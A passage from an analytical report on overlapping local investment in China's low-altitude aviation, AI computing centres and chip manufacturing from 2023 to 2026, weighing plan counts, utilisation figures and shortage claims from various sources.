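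The Party had given provinces a reason to disregard Li's warning when it named the robot industry as one of six new drivers of growth in its guidelines for drafting the 2026–2030 plan. By June 2026, 25 of the 31 provincial plans contained "embodied AI", the official term for AI in robots and other machines that act in the physical world.

None of these warnings specified which provinces should stay out of which industries, so a mayor could agree that not every city should make robots and still believe that his own should.

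### Low-altitude flight in 257 city plans

The low-altitude economy spread most visibly through the new local plans. The term covers commercial use of the airspace above rooftops and below the height at which airliners fly. Today that mostly means drones that spray crops or inspect power lines, but companies also hope to carry passengers in small electric aircraft. The government has included the term in every annual work report since 2024, and in 2026 it raised the industry's status to "emerging pillar industry".

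Several provinces were already adding the low-altitude economy to the proposals for their own five-year plans in December 2025, according to Global Times' *Chinese localities to boost low-altitude economy during 15th Five-Year period* (2025). The research institute of the business news group Yicai reviewed the 291 publicly available city plans for 2026–2030 and found that 257 of them, or 88%, listed low-altitude and general aviation (flying outside the scheduled airlines) among their emerging or future industries, up from 23 in the 2021–2025 plans. In the commentary *257座城市要搞低空经济，怎么看？*, Yicai editor 秦 (2026) asks whether China needs so many cities to develop this industry at once, or has the conditions for it.

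The institute also counted the industries that now support these cities. Food and farm-product processing was the most common, in 149 cities, followed by modern agriculture in 145, high-end equipment in 126, tourism in 118 and logistics in 101. Aviation needs suitable airspace, trained people and some experience of building aircraft, and a city that depends on food processing may have none of these. Qin accepts that many of the plans are realistic but thinks the rest reflect a wish to move into more modern industries.

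The institute also compared the old and new plans of 285 cities. The average city had dropped about eight industries and added about eight, replacing nearly half of its list in five years. A factory takes years to build and longer to pay for itself, so a city that invested in all its listed industries would keep abandoning them half-finished. More likely, many of the dropped industries had never got much further than the plan. The institute cautions that a new list doesn't necessarily mean a city's economy has changed.

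秦 attributes the copying to the usual rivalry between local officials, which grows stronger when investors and the press are also enthusiastic. Adding an industry to a plan takes only one paragraph, so mayors have reason to include almost everything, even industries they privately doubt, such as flying taxis.

Flying taxis may not arrive soon. China Economic Review's *The low-altitude economy* (2026) cites the founder of a state-funded company who expects drones to carry people and freight over China's major cities within three or four years. The magazine is sceptical because one drone falling into a crowd could set the industry back. It compares the forecast to predictions that China's currency will become fully convertible, which has long been expected within a few years.

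Even the most promising counties lack much of the infrastructure. In September 2026 an industry group and two partners screened 1,857 counties and ranked the 100 with the greatest potential for low-altitude business. Only about 28% of the 100 had a general aviation airport, according to ChinaTechNews' *China Unveils Top 100 County List to Fuel Drone Economy Expansion* (2026). The lack of an airport matters a great deal for a county that hopes to attract companies flying larger aircraft, but less for much of the industry, since crop-spraying drones, for example, don't need one.

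### What a mention in a plan is worth

The institute's total of 257 counts mentions, whether or not they involve investment. A city that pays 2 billion yuan towards an aircraft factory would add one to the total, and so would a city that hires a contractor to spray its rice fields. Only the first is making a risky investment in an industry, since the second is buying a service that may well be worth the money.

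In June 2026 Anhui's provincial government issued a three-year plan for low-altitude flight, described in Anhui News' *Anhui Unveils Three-Year Roadmap for Low-Altitude Economy Development* (2026). By 2028 the government aims to have 5 million hours of low-altitude flight a year, more than 300 operating companies and 100 demonstration projects. Farming and forestry are a priority, with a target of more than 45,000 agricultural drones. Drones are also to inspect 500 kilometres of expressway and 20,000 kilometres of power lines a year.

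Most of these targets are for using drones, so Anhui is creating demand for an industry that China already has, which is a fairly cheap way to take part. But officials can reach the headline target, for hours in the air, by paying for flights that nobody would otherwise order. The province also says it wants the business to be commercially sustainable, which is much harder to measure than flight hours.

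The risk can be large even if few cities act on what they wrote. If one in ten of the 257 cities subsidised an aircraft factory with 2 billion yuan, the same amount as in the invented battery project, China would have 26 new factories and the cities would have spent 52 billion yuan. If only one in a hundred did so, there would be two or three factories and no problem, and the institute's count is consistent with either case.

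It can also miss investment, because the institute looked at plans of cities at prefecture level and above, while the costliest mistakes may happen lower down, as with Hongxin, which a single Wuhan district brought in. Shanghai has had similar overlap among its districts. *上海重构产业地图逻辑* (金, 2026) describes how the city's industrial plan of August 2026 tries to stop them from duplicating projects and courting the same companies. The plan concentrates chips in Pudong, Lingang and Jiading, and AI in Pudong and Xuhui. A city government can enforce such a division because it ranks above the districts, but only the central government could do the same for the whole country.

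The best available figures for AI and chips are for provinces. For *差异化布局 AI发展“一盘棋”初具雏形* (2026), reporters at the state-run economic newspaper 经济参考报 searched all 31 provincial plans for terms related to both. *31省份"十五五"规划纲要全部出齐，未来产业"一域一策"差异化布局浮现* (2026), an article on the business site Huxiu (虎嗅网), covers the future industries.

| Term | Provincial plans that contain it, out of 31 | Counted by |
|---|---|---|
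| Artificial intelligence | 31 | 经济参考报 |
| Computing power | 31 | 经济参考报 |
| Large models | 30 | 经济参考报 |
| Hydrogen | 29 | 虎嗅网 |
| Biomanufacturing | 28 | 虎嗅网 |
| Embodied AI | 25 | 虎嗅网 |
| Semiconductors | 25 | 经济参考报 |
| Chips | 23 | 经济参考报 |
| Integrated circuits | 21 | 经济参考报 |

The last three terms mean nearly the same thing, yet the choice among them changes the result by four provinces. The total of 31 for AI is even less informative because it includes plans that discuss using AI as well as building it. Shanghai's planners, for example, write about AI for diagnosing patients and running hospitals. Every province has hospitals, and using the same software in all of them would hardly be duplication. Model development is far more concentrated. Most of the 169 landmark AI models launched worldwide between January 2025 and September 2026 came from just 11 cities or urban regions, according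 to Yicai Global's *Chinese Cities Use Local Strengths to Play Leading Role in Global AI Boom* (2026).

Counting how often a word appears does not show whether a province is following fashion or has found a niche. The term for AI occurs more than 1,370 times in the 31 plans, and 188 of these are in the plan of Guangxi, a relatively poor region on the Vietnamese border. The national plan has only 52, according to an expert in DigiChina's *Technology in China’s 15th Five-Year Plan* (2026). 张, 崔 and 狄 (2026), in *拆解了31省市超200万字的“十五五”规划文本，我们发现了这些“热词”*, also found that Guangxi used the term more than any other province relative to the length of its plan. Guangxi might be following fashion more than any other province. Or it might have found a niche, since it wants to host a centre for AI cooperation with South-East Asia, which few other provinces could plausibly do. The same study also shows how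 word counts can mislead, since 29 provincial plans mention the Yangtze River Delta, a region of only four provinces.

经济参考报 concludes from the same plans that a national division of labour is taking shape. An analyst it interviewed described Beijing as the brain, the Yangtze delta as the trunk, the Pearl River delta as the place where AI is put to use, and the centre and west as support. The analyst counted 31 AI-related listed companies based in Beijing, which supports part of this description. The rest of the evidence has the same weakness as the evidence for copying. It comes from what officials wrote, and after two years of instructions to suit local conditions, planners know to describe their province's AI strategy as distinctive.

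The counts show how quickly local governments take up a signal from Beijing. The number of city plans that included low-altitude flight rose from 23 to 257 after the central government began to promote it. Some cities may have earlier listed drones under another heading, but relabelling can hardly explain most of an elevenfold rise. The increase also fits Fang and colleagues' finding that cities have followed the central government's choice of industries more closely since 2013.

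There is evidence that investment in hydrogen followed the official language. 祝 reports that on 20 October 2026 the NDRC official Ren Zhongbao described investment in parts of the industry as running hot. The NDRC was preparing a scheme to decide where major projects should go and to steer local governments towards different roles. It had apparently concluded that advising 29 provinces to be selective was not enough.

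### The same risk in the national plan

The national plan for 2026–2030, published in March 2026, combines encouragement with caution. In a translation by EUCLERA, an EU-China legal project, the *Outline of the 15th Five-Year Plan (2026-2030)* acknowledges that "the contradiction between strong supply and weak demand is acute" and that reducing the risks from local government debt remains a heavy task. It repeats that China should develop new quality productive forces in line with local conditions. Xinhua notes that the plan also calls for clusters of emerging industries to be distinctive and to complement one another.

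The drafters also gave every province the same list of future industries: quantum technology, biomanufacturing, hydrogen and nuclear fusion, brain-computer interfaces, embodied AI and sixth-generation mobile networks. According to 虎嗅网, relatively few provinces chose quantum technology or fusion, and those that did, such as Guangdong, Jiangsu and Shanghai, mostly had strong economies and research institutes. Nearly all chose hydrogen and biomanufacturing. Most provinces seem to know that they can't compete in industries that need rare scientists and expensive laboratories, and the crowding is worst in industries that look easy to enter.

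In spring 2026, when the last provincial plans were coming out, an article in the Party's journal *Qiushi* (cited by 虎嗅网) warned that a rush into future industries could easily end in duplicated construction because those industries are so uncertain. That summer, the Politburo nonetheless called for efforts to build new pillar industries in the second half of the year.

For computing infrastructure, the national planners went beyond general advice and called for coordinated siting and orderly construction. Kendra Schaefer of the consultancy Trivium China, writing for DigiChina, sees this as an attempt to regain control over where new data centres go, after local governments raced to build them to meet official targets, often without regard for power supply or actual demand.

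## AI computing centres: idle capacity beside a shortage, 2023 to 2026

Western China had too many data centres before the AI boom began. Guizhou, Inner Mongolia and other places started building large ones around 2015 because land and electricity were cheap and cool air kept the machines from overheating. In April 2022 fewer than half of the racks (the cabinets that hold servers) in western data centres contained any equipment, according to 中国电子报 (2022), an electronics industry newspaper.

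By then the NDRC was promoting "Eastern Data, Western Compute", a programme to move computing from the crowded coast to the interior. In 2022 the east had 80% of the country's computing power and the west had 70% of its renewable energy, according to *“Eastern Data, Western Compute” is Fake*, an article by Irene and Nick in the newsletter ChinaTalk. The NDRC also expected capital, talent and technology to follow the data to poorer provinces.

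From 2023 local governments also built AI computing centres. According to *中国算力过剩是个伪命题* (观察者网, 2026), companies were racing to train large language models, and many cities assumed that developers would come to whoever had the biggest cluster of AI chips. The industry ministry (MIIT) encouraged local governments by setting yearly national targets for 2023 to 2025 in its *Action Plan for the High-Quality Development of Computing Power Infrastructure*.

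Computing centres suit mayors particularly well because a city can register one as infrastructure, put it on the books of a state-owned company, raise policy funds and bank loans for it, show it to visiting investors, and easily report its size. *全国500座智算中心* (赛格大道, 2026) points out that officials count investment, racks and PFLOPS (one PFLOPS is a quadrillion calculations per second), while companies count the hours they can sell and the cost of running a model. A centre can therefore score well on the officials' measures for years without having a customer.

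Construction soon spread to small counties and towns. China had 458 tenders for AI computing centres in 2024, and Dong'e county in Shandong planned to spend 1.5 billion yuan. *Backlash vs boom* (Chen, 2026) reports that in July 2026 the authorities announced a 100 billion yuan computing park on a barren island in Shatian, a coastal town in Guangdong. That is not far below the 128 billion yuan once planned for the Hongxin chip plant. Jiashan, a county in Zhejiang, has opened the first half of a 5 billion yuan centre, but the county borders Shanghai and so has many potential customers nearby.

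### How a centre earns money

The operator of an AI computing centre buys servers fitted with AI chips, links them into a cluster and rents them out. Each chip is mounted on a circuit board called a card. Customers who train large models from scratch usually pay per server per month. Those who adapt a finished model, or run it to answer requests (inference), usually pay by the card-hour (one card for one hour). These terms come from a price survey for *人工智能算力基础设施赋能研究报告* (2025), a report by the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), a research institute under the industry ministry.

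Most of a centre's costs stay the same whether or not anyone uses it. The chips lose value as better ones appear, and the operator still has to pay for staff, network lines and the building. Half-empty centres are therefore as prone to price wars as half-empty factories.

Hongjing Technology, a listed company that used to build "smart city" systems, shows how quickly firms entered the business and how thin profits became. Computing services rose from 15% of its revenue in 2023 to 91% in the first half of 2025, while their gross margin fell from 19.6% to 11.75%, according to its auditor, 华兴会计师事务所 (2025). The company both assembles machines for others and rents them out, so a change in the mix of the two may explain part of the fall in margin.

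Science and Technology Daily, a state newspaper, reported the best-known case of an idle centre, which Irene and Nick retell. A western city, which the newspaper did not name, built a centre for about 1,000 cards more than 20 kilometres out of town, for the cool weather, cheap land and clean power. Fewer than 50% of the racks were filled, and the installed servers ran at less than 30% of their capacity. If all the racks were meant to hold similar machines, less than 15% of the planned capacity was in use. Operating costs exceeded 30 million yuan a year.

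A thousand cards running all year would provide 8.76 million card-hours, so 30 million yuan would come to about 3.4 yuan per card-hour. At 15% use it comes to about 23 yuan, and that may not include the cost of the chips. No customer would pay nearly seven times a fully used centre's cost per card-hour for the same service, so the owner has to bear most of the loss. The owner is often a local government financing vehicle that already has large debts.

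### Five ways to measure use

The figure of under 30% is hard to interpret because "utilisation" can mean several things. 观察者网 distinguishes five measures, which the table shows for a hypothetical centre with room for 1,000 cards.

| Measure | What is counted | Invented centre | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Racks filled | Places with equipment in them | 800 of 1,000 places | 80% |
| Machines switched on | Installed cards that are running | 720 of 800 cards | 90% |
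| Capacity sold | Installed cards that customers pay for | 600 of 800 cards | 75% |
| Chip load | Card-hours spent on actual jobs | Equal to 400 of 800 cards | 50% |
| Effective training use | Useful calculations, compared with the chips' theoretical maximum | Equal to 160 of 800 cards | 20% |

The city and a critic could both be truthful if the city reported 80% or 90% and the critic reported 20%. The share of theoretical maximum output is low even in good centres, because chips in a large cluster spend much of their time waiting for data from one another. CAICT found that 40–50% counts as good in practice. If the newspaper's 30% measured this share, the installed servers in the western city were performing not far from normal, and the main problem was the empty racks. If it measured the share of hours in which the servers had any work, they were idle most of the time.

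The owner of a computing centre cares most about how much capacity it sells, because a customer who reserves a card and leaves it idle still pays the rent. That idle card is still a waste for the country. Sales are also a weaker measure of demand when the government pays part of the bill. Local governments began issuing vouchers for computing power in 2023, according to The Strategist's *Abundant electricity isn’t enough*.

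### Why the machines stand idle

Cheap electricity turned out to be a weak reason to build data centres far from customers. The NDRC had argued that power can account for 70% of a data centre's operating costs, but those exclude the chips and the building. A ChinaTalk analyst estimates that electricity makes up only about 5% of a large AI centre's total cost over three years. Halving the price of power would then save about 2.5% of the total, which an operator can easily lose through extra network lines or a few weeks without a customer.

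Remote centres also struggle to find staff. A 2021 industry survey found that 87.5% of data-centre workers were in north, east and south China. Some eastern companies refuse to move their work west because signals take time to cross the country, but this delay matters for fewer uses than one might expect. CAICT considers a delay of about 50 milliseconds acceptable for text chat and 200 for generating images, and signals between the programme's hubs already mostly arrive within 20. A chatbot could run in Gansu, although a factory robot in Suzhou probably could not be controlled from there.

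Some western centres are busy. In Qingyang, a poor city in Gansu and one of the hubs, the operator of a 10,000-card cluster told 环球网 that the cluster has run at close to 80% since it opened in 2024. Its customers include the photo-app company Meitu. Xiyun, a data-centre company in Zhongwei in Ningxia, had nearly half its racks empty at the end of 2020. *从存到算,百人团队“算”出近2亿营收*, by 徐 and 焦, reports that the company gave up storage customers to make room for AI servers, and that its revenue fell from 30 million yuan to under 10 million in 2022 before growing to nearly 200 million. Both accounts come from state media looking for success stories and don't show what is typical, but they show that a remote site can work if the operator finds customers whose jobs can be done there.

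The choice of chips is often a bigger obstacle. After the United States restricted exports, many centres bought Chinese chips from several makers. Most AI developers write their programs for CUDA, Nvidia's software for its own chips. Engineers may have to rewrite and test parts of the code to move a model to another make of chip, and the model may then run more slowly, so customers will not switch to save a little rent. Even identical chips are of limited use if the links between them are slow. 观察者网 estimates that a badly connected cluster of 1,000 cards may do less work than a well-tuned one of 200.

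Many centres were also too small for the work their planners had in mind. Training a leading model takes thousands to tens of thousands of chips working together for weeks or months, so a city with 1,000 chips could not have hosted it. Fewer companies now attempt such training. DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, released a strong model in early 2025 that anyone could download, and most businesses found it cheaper to use or adapt such models than to train their own.

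CAICT's *智能算力服务研究报告* (2026) forecasts that demand will shift from over 70% training to over 70% inference. The timing is uncertain, because a forecast cited in the same report already put inference at 72.6% of China's AI computing in 2025. The shift should in principle help small centres, since inference does not require a huge cluster. Lichuan, a small mountain city in Hubei, installed DeepSeek's models in its computing centre in February 2025, and CAICT reports that the centre was more than 80% full within three months of opening. But inference customers want a ready-to-use service with software and support, and many local centres were set up only to rent out machines.

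### Where the national figures come from

The most quoted count of AI computing centres is probably unreliable. 赛格大道 reported that more than 500 were in use in June 2026 and nearly 400 more were planned or being built. It attributed these figures to the National Data Administration, the government's data regulator, but named no document. In late 2024, Science and Technology Daily had counted nearly 150 in operation and nearly 400 planned or being built, about 550 in all. In July 2026, 观察者网 also wrote of over 500 centres, but included those that were unfinished or only planned.

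The more likely explanation is that someone mistook an old total, which already included unfinished projects, for the number of centres in operation, and then added the unfinished projects again. It is also possible that more than 350 centres opened in 18 months and that just as many new projects replaced them. Total capacity is better documented. China had 788,000 PFLOPS of AI computing capacity in mid-2025 by CAICT's count, and 1.59 million at the end of the year by the data regulator's, according to CCPIT's *China ranks second globally in intelligent computing power* (2026). 赛格大道's figure of 2.45 million for June 2026 would continue that growth.

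The most precise figure for actual use is one that 赛格大道 attributes to CAICT. In 2025, customers used 1.4 billion of the roughly 3.8 billion card-hours available at China's AI computing centres, or 36.8%. That capacity equals only about 434,000 cards running all year. Yet companies in China bought more than 2.7 million AI cards in 2024 alone, according to figures from the research firm IDC cited by CAICT, so the 36.8% cannot cover most of the country's AI chips. It may cover only centres that rent to the public, and leave out the machines that big technology companies keep for themselves, which are likely to be the busiest.

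The estimate of about 30% comes from the AI research institute of Inspur, one of China's largest server makers. 观察者网 and 赛格大道 both repeat it without saying which of the five measures Inspur used. Inspur has no obvious reason to exaggerate how many servers are idle, since it sells them. A Reuters source gave a similar estimate of 20–30%, but only for some data centres. None of these figures supports 赛格大道's own claim that more than half of the 500 centres are empty, since every centre could be about a third full.

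The most alarming estimate, quoted in JPMorgan's *Beyond the Benchmarks*, is that up to 80% of China's data centres might be idle. It is also the weakest because, as 观察者网 objects, it combines AI centres with supercomputers, cloud services and ordinary data centres that rent out rack space. For example, it would include an empty storage hall in Guizhou from 2016 that could not be used to train a model.

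### A count of buildings, and a shortage

In September 2026 the research firm SemiAnalysis published *The Chinese AI Infrastructure Boom* (Everlyn, Patel and Schaabi, 2026), which counted capacity building by building. It tracked more than 1,000 data centres run by over 60 operators and found a total capacity of over 24 gigawatts, more than Europe, the Middle East and Africa together. About another 20 gigawatts have a planned opening date. Everlyn, Patel and Schaabi call the belief that "China is empty" a lazy assumption.

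Capacity in gigawatts measures how much power the buildings can supply to machines, even if the buildings are empty. Tenancy is stronger evidence against the claim that 80% of China's data centres are idle. ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, occupies about a fifth of the delivered capacity and rents nearly all of what it occupies. If the claim were true, ByteDance would be the only user, and Alibaba, Tencent, the banks and the state would have no servers running.

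Electricity use also makes it unlikely that China's data centres were four-fifths empty. The country's computing centres consumed 170 billion kilowatt-hours in 2025, according to 观察者网, an average of about 19 gigawatts. This includes cooling and may cover buildings that SemiAnalysis left out, so dividing it by SemiAnalysis's 24 gigawatts does not give a utilisation rate.

This does not refute the lower figures for local AI centres. Everlyn and colleagues agree that vacancy is high and that developers compete heavily on price. They say this is because Chinese operators built for many small customers, and AI companies then wanted a few very large sites. They also sell the data behind their count to investors, who have more use for it if the market is growing.

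The big cloud companies, meanwhile, complain of a shortage. Alibaba's chief executive, Wu Yongming, told investors that hardly any card in its cloud servers was idle. 观察者网 reports that advanced computing is also tight at Tencent, ByteDance, Huawei and the three state telecoms companies. *China faces AI compute divide as advanced capacity falls short* (Liang, 2026) attributes this to fast-growing use of tokens, the small pieces of text that models read and write. Chinese models processed about 100 billion tokens a day in early 2024 and more than 140 trillion a day in March 2026, according to official data in CAICT's 2026 report. A shortage of advanced chips makes it harder to meet this demand, and several companies rent computing power abroad.

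Cloud companies have reasons to talk of a shortage, since such talk supports high prices and pleases shareholders. But they are also spending their own money. Alibaba, Tencent and Baidu together invested $20 billion in the second quarter of 2026, more than twice as much as a year earlier, and for the first time on record all three spent more cash than they took in. This shows that they expect demand, but investors in a bubble would behave similarly, and customers may not pay enough to cover the cost.

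People in the industry increasingly describe the idle capacity and the shortage together. "Surplus and shortage of computing power exist at the same time," Zheng Zheng, a manager at a Shanghai network company, told a conference in November 2026, according to Yicai Global's *China's Computing Power Sector Faces Resource Mismatch, Experts Say* (2026). Zheng described three mismatches. Training needs large clusters, while inference needs small ones. Customers are in places that lack power rather than where it is cheap. Cards are scarce at busy hours and idle at night because operators do not offer lower night prices to spread the work. A Tencent manager at the same event said demand was growing three times as fast as supply.

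A state newspaper, a ministry's research institute and a server maker, which have different interests, all found that many centres built by local governments or their companies have far more capacity than they can sell. Science and Technology Daily called this "blind" construction divorced from real needs. These centres' share of the national total is unknown, and there is no sound national utilisation rate. Much of what the localities built is of little use to the companies that need more computing power, and China's AI industry as a whole has no surplus.

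### Limits, pooling and a bigger national plan

The central government has tried to slow construction with utilisation thresholds. The NDRC set a goal of getting at least 60% of the country's data centres into use, according to Sixth Tone's *Can China’s Unused Data Centers Get a Second Life?*. The Strategist describes a stricter rule that bars a city from adding a large data centre while its existing ones run below 50%.

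The effect of such a rule depends on which measure officials use. The invented centre in the table passes easily if they count filled racks but fails if they count useful calculations. A city could raise its rate by buying servers that nobody needs. The rule can also block a good project because an earlier one failed. If it had applied to Zhongwei in 2020, when Xiyun's racks were nearly half empty, it might have prevented a competitor from building the AI centre that customers wanted. It also does not restrict towns that have no data centre yet, such as those now entering the sector.

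Planners hope to fill the existing centres by connecting them. Under a 2025 plan, the industry ministry wants common standards and trading platforms by the end of 2026 and a network by 2028 that lets customers find and use almost any public computing capacity in the country. The data regulator promised in May 2026 to speed up development of this network, according to China Daily's *China to speed up development of nationwide computing network* (2026). The 2026–2030 plan also includes the network.

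Pooling can help with the mismatch between day and night, and it gives small centres access to customers elsewhere. Better scheduling within a centre also helps. CAICT's *云计算产业发展研究报告* (2026) reports that matching models, chips and clusters more closely raised utilisation in 1,000-card training jobs from under 40% to over 60%.

Early results from the platforms are modest, however. Wuxi, a rich city near Shanghai, connected 20 centres with 3,555 PFLOPS. By late 2025 its platform had served only 17 companies and sold computing worth 24 million yuan, according to CAICT. The western centre with 1,000 cards spends more than that on operations in a year. Trading platforms also cannot make a customer's program run on chips that are incompatible with it.

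Other measures encourage more building. In November 2025 the government began paying up to half of the electricity bill for data centres that use Chinese chips, according to The Strategist. The subsidy helps existing centres attract customers but also makes new ones look profitable. That same month, CAICT advised local governments to plan their centres around local industries and avoid a rush to build.

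In June 2026 Bloomberg reported a plan to spend 2 trillion yuan on a national network of data centres over five years. According to Trivium China's *China’s USD 295 billion AI buildout is old news* (2026), officials had given the same figure in January 2025 as the total investment they expected from their data infrastructure guidelines. The sum averages about 400 billion yuan a year, whereas ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent alone were expected to invest about 680 billion in 2026, by the figures in 赛格大道, although part of that goes abroad and some may also count towards the national total.

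The plan could reduce the waste if it directs money to places that already have customers, or add to it if every province demands a share. Its planners also want at least 80% of the chips to be Chinese, but Chinese factories cannot make enough advanced ones.

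## Chips: how much capacity is surplus and how much is missing, 2023 to 2026

"Chip overcapacity" can refer to three Chinese markets whose conditions differed greatly by 2026. Mature chips manage power, drive screens and control car parts. Advanced AI chips do the calculations in computing centres. Memory chips store data, briefly while a machine works on it (DRAM) or permanently (flash). A plant built for one kind can't easily switch to another, so a city with idle capacity in mature chips can't use it to relieve a shortage of AI chips.

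State investors help pay for all three. In May 2024 the Finance Ministry, the big state banks and other state investors set up a third round of the Big Fund with registered capital of 344 billion yuan, slightly more than the first two rounds raised together. Investment in Chinese chip companies reached 331.1 billion yuan in the first nine months of 2026, more than in all of 2025, according to *国产芯片正在准备三级跳* (冯大白, 2026). That total includes investment in companies that design chips and pay others to make them, so it does not measure investment in new factories.

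### Mature chips: full factories and modest returns

The case for a surplus was strongest in 2023, when phones and computers sold badly and SMIC, China's largest contract chipmaker, used about three-quarters of its capacity. SMIC used 97.3% in the third quarter of 2026, up from 95.8% a year earlier, according to *大赚28.5亿元！中芯国际，最新季度业绩公布* (文, 2026).

SMIC calculates this rate by dividing the wafers it produces by its estimated capacity. A company can therefore report a high rate by building up inventory or by cutting prices to win orders. Prices are a useful check, and SMIC's rose. Its revenue per wafer was about 11% higher than a year before, and its gross margin rose from 22.0% to 29.9%, according to 凤凰网's *中芯国际2026年第三季度业绩成色如何？* (2026). Some of the increase came from a shift to more expensive products. But *SMIC posts record $3B quarter and hikes wafer prices* (James, 2026) reports that SMIC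 had also told customers in the summer to expect "fairer pricing", meaning higher prices.

Hua Hong, a contract chipmaker that belongs to a Shanghai state-owned group, ran at 102.9% of rated capacity in the third quarter of 2026, down from 108.7% a year earlier, according to its results. (A well-run plant can exceed 100% because rated capacity is an estimate.) It shipped 11.5% more wafers than a year earlier, which suggests that its capacity had grown by about 18%. The extra shipments equalled about 70% of the added capacity, and the factories were still full. For some products, Hua Hong had twice as many orders as it could fill, according to 第一财经's *壹评级* (2026).

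So the two companies had no general surplus of mature capacity in 2026. Smaller plants may be doing worse without it being publicly known, because a factory doesn't have to publish its utilisation rate unless its owner is listed. SMIC's figure also covers its whole business, including any advanced chips it makes.

China has nearly 30% of the world's capacity for chips of 28 nanometres and above, according to 金证研 (2026), in *AI芯片行业*. This share is less worrying for other countries because the plants do not depend on exports. Ma (2026) reports in *SMIC's Q3 net profit more than doubles as domestic chip substitution accelerates* that SMIC made 90.8% of its sales in China. Hsiao (2026), in *China's foundries have won the mature-node argument, not the self-sufficiency one*, also attributes the full factories largely to Chinese customers buying Chinese wafers. But many of the chips leave the country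 inside phones, cars and appliances, so foreign chipmakers can still lose business to them.

Much of the demand comes indirectly from AI. SMIC's co-chief executive, Zhao Haijun, said in May 2026 that AI was taking up capacity abroad, so consumer electronics makers were moving orders to China. AI servers also need mature chips to manage power and move data. Zhao added that customers were stocking up because they feared shortages, according to 虎嗅网's *DeepSeek为什么要16000张卡？* (2026). These customers can stop ordering suddenly once they have enough stock.

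Demand for other chips is weak. Smartphones brought in 14.3% of SMIC's wafer revenue in the third quarter, down from 21.5% a year earlier. The broker's note *中芯国际(688981)2026年三季度业绩点评* (付 and 王, 2026) reports that SMIC moved capacity from phones and some consumer products to chips that support AI systems. SMIC's managers expect supply to stay tight in 2027 but see no basis for raising the prices of phone chips and cheaper consumer chips.

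A fall in AI spending would sharply reduce these plants' margins because many of their costs are fixed. Depreciation, the yearly charge for wear on buildings and machines, makes up about 42% of SMIC's cost of sales. If utilisation fell back to 75% and all other costs fell in step with output, the gross margin would drop from 29.9% to about 21%. If prices also lost the past year's increase, the margin would be about 12%, from which SMIC would still have to pay for research and administration.

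Returns are modest even in good times. Hua Hong's annualised return on equity was 6.8% in the third quarter of 2026, when its factories were full and its prices were rising. It was 3.2% a year earlier, when the factories were even fuller. A private investor could reasonably decline to build a plant for such returns, but Hua Hong is building a third production line in Wuxi.

### AI chips: where the figure of 2.6 million comes from

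In the article on idle computing centres, 赛格大道 wrote that one SMIC production line could make about 2.6 million AI chips in 2026, while demand for Chinese AI chips was at least 4.2 million. Both figures had appeared two months earlier in 钛媒体's column *华为43%，寒武11%*, which gives no source for them.

The columnist's arithmetic is poor. It assumes that the line makes 70,000 wafers a month throughout 2026, though that is the target for the end of the year. The estimate works out to 840,000 wafers, with about three AI chips from each. A wafer has room for about 60 of the largest chips, so even a plant where most chips are defective should get more than three usable ones per wafer, unless it uses most of its wafers for other products, such as phone processors. The customers' shares don't match the total either. Huawei supposedly has 15,000 wafers a month, or 43%, and the chip designer Cambricon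 3,000 to 4,000, or 9–11%. Both percentages would be right if the line made 35,000 wafers a month, half the stated number.

The research firm IDC counted about 2 million AI chips shipped in China in the first half of 2026. Chinese companies supplied about 64% of them, or roughly 1.28 million. Doubling that to estimate the full year gives about 2.6 million, so the columnist's total may be reasonable even though it had a weaker basis.

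*算力，靠抢！* (2026), from state television's finance channel 央视财经, gave a higher figure. It put 2026 deliveries of Chinese AI chips at about 3 million and demand at about 4 million, citing an unnamed industry survey. To reach 3 million, Chinese companies would have to ship about a third more in the second half of the year than in the first, which is plausible.

| Chinese AI chips | Million | What it measures |
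|---|---|---|
| 2025, IDC | 1.65 | Shipments by Chinese companies |
| First half of 2026, IDC | About 1.28 | Shipments by Chinese companies |
| 2026, 钛媒体 | 2.6 | Claimed output of one SMIC line |
| 2026, 央视财经 | About 3 | Expected deliveries |
| 2026, 央视财经 | About 4 | Expected demand |
| 2026, 钛媒体 | 4.2 | Expected demand |

Shipments by Chinese companies can differ from the output of Chinese factories, because companies can ship chips from stock or have them made by foreign manufacturers. Baidu's chip unit, Kunlunxin, had mainly used Samsung's plants and was moving production to SMIC in 2026, according to 钛媒体. SMIC says that it makes only supporting chips, not the main AI processors, although James calls it China's only manufacturer of 7-nanometre-class chips. SMIC is under American sanctions, so it has good reason to say little about this, and its accounts don't show whether it makes the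 processors.

Demand is even harder to measure. *2026上半年數據！輝達中國AI晶片出貨大減44% 市佔1/3強* (劉, 2026) reports that the United States limits what Nvidia may sell to China and that Beijing requires Chinese companies to get approval before importing even the permitted chips. Some of the 4 million orders would go to Nvidia if both governments allowed it. Buyers in a shortage also tend to order from several suppliers at once and cancel later.

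The evidence of a real shortage is still strong. Nvidia's shipments to China fell by 44% to 678,000 in the first half of 2026, while Huawei's rose from just over 300,000 to 572,000, according to 凤凰网's *IDC：本土对手崛起 英伟达在华数据中心AI芯片份额降至34%* (2026). The growth rates that 金证研 reports imply that total shipments rose by only about 5%, while the big cloud companies more than doubled their investment. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, said he would pay much more for Huawei's cards and that production was the only bottleneck.

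A chip count also doesn't measure differences in quality. Li (2026) reports in *China's AI chip share tops 50%, but Nvidia still rules frontier training* that Chinese companies had more than half of the market by July 2026, but Nvidia still dominated the training of the most advanced models.

### How large the gap is for advanced chips in general

The investment bank Goldman Sachs estimates a much larger gap. In August 2026 it calculated that Chinese plants met only 8% of the country's demand for advanced wafers in 2025 and forecast that they would meet 66% in 2035. 财新网's *高盛：未来10年中国先进制程芯片供需缺口缩至34%* (2026) reported the forecast, and 虎嗅网 gives more details.

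Goldman's missing 92% measures China's dependence on other countries. Foreign factories supplied much of it, so customers did not go without the full amount. The television channel's figures, by contrast, mean that about a quarter of the orders for Chinese AI chips would go unfilled in 2026.

Goldman assumes that 23% of SMIC's advanced chips work in 2026 and that this yield will reach 75% in 2035. That improvement alone would more than triple output from the same number of wafers. The columnist put the yield at just over 50% in 2025. Neither figure comes from SMIC. If the columnist is right, SMIC already gets about twice as many working chips from each wafer as Goldman assumes, but has less room to improve.

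Goldman expects supply to grow by 46% a year for ten years, or about 44-fold. Better yields alone would not achieve that, so Goldman is also counting on a great deal of construction. It expects Chinese chip companies' capital spending to reach $82 billion in 2030, according to 东方财富网's *高盛上调预测：2030年中国芯片业资本开支将达820亿美元* (2026).

### Too many designers for one production line

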